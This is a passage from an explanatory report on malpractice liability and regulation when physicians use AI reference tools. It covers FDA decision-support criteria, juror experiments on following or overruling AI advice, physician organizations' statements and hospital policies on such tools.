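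Under the third criterion, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends a single option when only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance also covers advice to consult a specialist. Software may sort patients with chronic low back pain into those who need conservative treatment and those who need a spine surgeon, but software that does the same for acute back injuries remains a device.

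For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users, the information the software needs, how its method works and how well it did in testing. It also recommends that the output flag missing patient data. Software for time-critical decisions can't meet this criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output and urgency increases automation bias. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. The FDA considers software a device if it is designed to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should get a particular drug, but an emergency physician can type much the same question into a general reference tool.

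The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to let users do, so a tool doesn't become a device because a physician ignores its links. But in the FDA's examples of acceptable software, the maker can expect the user to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the guidelines or studies behind the advice, and a busy generalist with a question outside her field may have neither.

A physician can open the one decisive citation between patients, which is usually enough to check a drug dose on a label but not to judge whether a trial in a rare blood disease applies to her patient. So in practice, physicians can probably meet the FDA's condition when they look up simple facts, but often can't when they ask the difficult questions that would otherwise go to a specialist.

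One of the FDA's examples of software that fails the fourth criterion ranks treatments for depression but doesn't give the user the full reports of the studies behind the ranking. An AI reference tool may have only the abstract of a paper if its maker hasn't licensed the journal. The guidance doesn't name any AI reference tool, so it's unclear whether the FDA would object to this.

Meeting the criteria doesn't protect the physician in a malpractice case. It might even weaken her defence, since the patient's lawyer could point out that she had easy access to the source.

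### How jurors judge physicians who use AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested whether jurors share the insurer's view. In March 2020, they gave about 2,000 US adults one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system that her hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The physician either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

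*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US adults. It also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Dose the physician gave | Dose the AI recommended | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians |
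|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German figure of 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

US adults rated a physician who agreed with the AI 1.22 points higher in 2020 and 0.42 points higher in 2023, whichever dose the physician gave. Giving the standard dose raised ratings less, by 0.68 points in 2020 and 0.29 points in 2023. Both effects shrank by more than half between the two years.

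Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage physicians from following AI. This fairly describes jurors, but many cases never reach them. A physician who kept to a clear standard of care would probably win before trial, even if a jury would have preferred her to follow the AI. The participants also heard no expert witnesses, and they judged a system that the hospital had adopted. They might be harsher on a physician who used a free website her hospital had never approved. No one in the scenario consulted a specialist, so the ratings can't show whether jurors would be more lenient toward a physician who relied on a colleague's advice.

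Rejecting AI advice looks riskier when the AI was right. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which potential jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells AI radiology software, gives the figures for the 1,334 participants.

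| What the radiologist missed | Found the radiologist liable when the AI had caught it | Found the radiologist liable when the AI had missed it too |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| Lung cancer | 78.7% | 63.5% |

When jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share who found the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Published error rates could therefore protect a physician who had good reason to overrule a tool. A generalist who overrules OpenEvidence can't yet cite a published error rate for the current version.

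The order of work also matters to jurors. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other he read it without the AI and then again with it. Participants were more likely to side with the patient after the single reading. The study was published in *Nature Health* in March, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that practices face a trade-off between the extra reading time and the lower liability. If the result extends to questions typed into a reference tool, a physician who writes down her own view first gains some legal protection as well as a check on the answer.

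### Professional bodies on AI and physicians' responsibility

Some in government and the AI industry now suggest that physicians could be liable for *not* using AI. At an event on 29 September, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that AI can give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" (Landi, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*). He added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without checking AI. Littrell reports that an OpenAI executive made a similar claim at the same event, which OpenAI helped to sponsor.

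The claim is legally premature. Skipping AI is malpractice only if a reasonably careful physician would have used it. In the AMA survey described earlier, most physicians used AI at work, but few of them used it to help with diagnoses. Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, but "piecemeal".

Six physician organizations replied within days in ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). Five represent family physicians, paediatricians, obstetricians and gynaecologists, internists, and surgeons, and the sixth, the AMA, represents the whole profession. They said describing AI as inherently better informed than physicians belittles physicians' expertise and could undermine patients' trust. They welcomed AI as a tool, but argued that physicians judge each patient in context and take responsibility for the care.

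They are right that the law holds the physician responsible. Their statement is weaker as a reply to Kennedy's practical argument that a physician with six minutes for a visit can't read a thousand-page record and AI can. The AMA has separately called for clear accountability when clinical AI is involved and for risk-based FDA oversight.

The Society of General Internal Medicine, whose field includes many of the generalists who use these tools, asks more of the companies that make them. *Recommendations for Clinicians, Technologists, and Healthcare Organizations* (Crowe, Shah and colleagues, 2024) sets out its position. HLTH's *Society Of General Internal Medicine Releases Position Statement On GenAI* (2024) reports that the society wants clinicians to evaluate generative AI as rigorously as any other medical innovation, and health organizations not to rush to replace clinicians with it.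 The society also tells developers not to assume that clinicians will "supervise" the AI and catch its mistakes. That objection applies directly to a tool whose terms disclaim medical advice and leave the physician to find every error.

### What hospitals allow

Epocrates reports that the American College of Physicians considers local governance essential because FDA review of AI-enabled devices is still limited. Hospitals have governed these tools differently. Pennic lists Johns Hopkins, Mount Sinai and NYU Langone among the institutions that helped OpenEvidence design its connection to patient records. OpenEvidence offers hospitals a contract covering patient data, and its tool can show a hospital's own protocols beside the published evidence.

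Many hospitalists at the Atlanta hospital described earlier used AI tools that the hospital had not endorsed. A stricter hospital can block such tools' websites on its computers, but physicians can still open them on their phones. Nobody seems to have counted how many hospitals block them.

A hospital also faces legal risk, since an employer can be liable for its staff's mistakes. Warren's son sued both Dinter and Dinter's hospital. Approving an AI tool lets the hospital choose the product and train people to use it, but also makes it harder for the hospital to blame a bad outcome on one physician's personal use of the tool. Tacconelli and colleagues point out that malpractice law often affects physicians indirectly, through hospital policies and insurers' advice.

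### Needless consultations and hidden use

Fear of liability leads to a needless consultation when the physician gains more protection than the patient loses. The rule for calling a specialist can include this. Let P be the value of the legal protection to the physician, in the same units as the cost of consulting. She then calls if:

r > ((C − P)/L + e) / (q + e)

In the grave case without dangerous delay, where L was 100, C was 1, q was 0.7 and e was 0.02, the threshold was 4%. If P is 3, the threshold falls to zero and she consults a specialist about every such patient. For a patient whose plan has only a 1% chance of being wrong, the consultation does about 2.3 units more harm than good, mostly because the specialist occasionally spoils a right plan. The man on apixaban could be such a patient once she has read the label and weighed him. When a plan has a 10% chance of being wrong, the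 same fear does no harm, because she should consult the specialist anyway.

The law also influences how a physician consults a specialist. A colleague consulted informally (a "curbside" consultation) usually owes the patient no legal duty, so a physician worried about liability gets more protection from a referral, the slowest and most expensive option. A specialist worried about *Warren* has a similar reason to stop answering questions by phone and ask to see the patient in clinic instead.

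A physician may be tempted to hide that she used an AI tool if she expects to be blamed for using it. Her hospital may not have approved the tool, and colleagues tend to think less of physicians who rely on AI. The jury experiments suggest that she may also prefer to leave the tool's advice out of the chart, because if she rejects advice that turns out to be right, a record of it could help the patient's lawyer.

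Leaving the AI tool out of the chart may not keep its use secret, because OpenEvidence has records of the questions physicians ask and a court might order the company to produce them. It also prevents the hospital from learning which answers led to mistakes. A hospital that approves the tool removes one reason to hide its use, but the physician may still worry about how a rejected recommendation will look in court. She can reduce that risk by recording why she rejected it, for example because the patient could not swallow the tablets.
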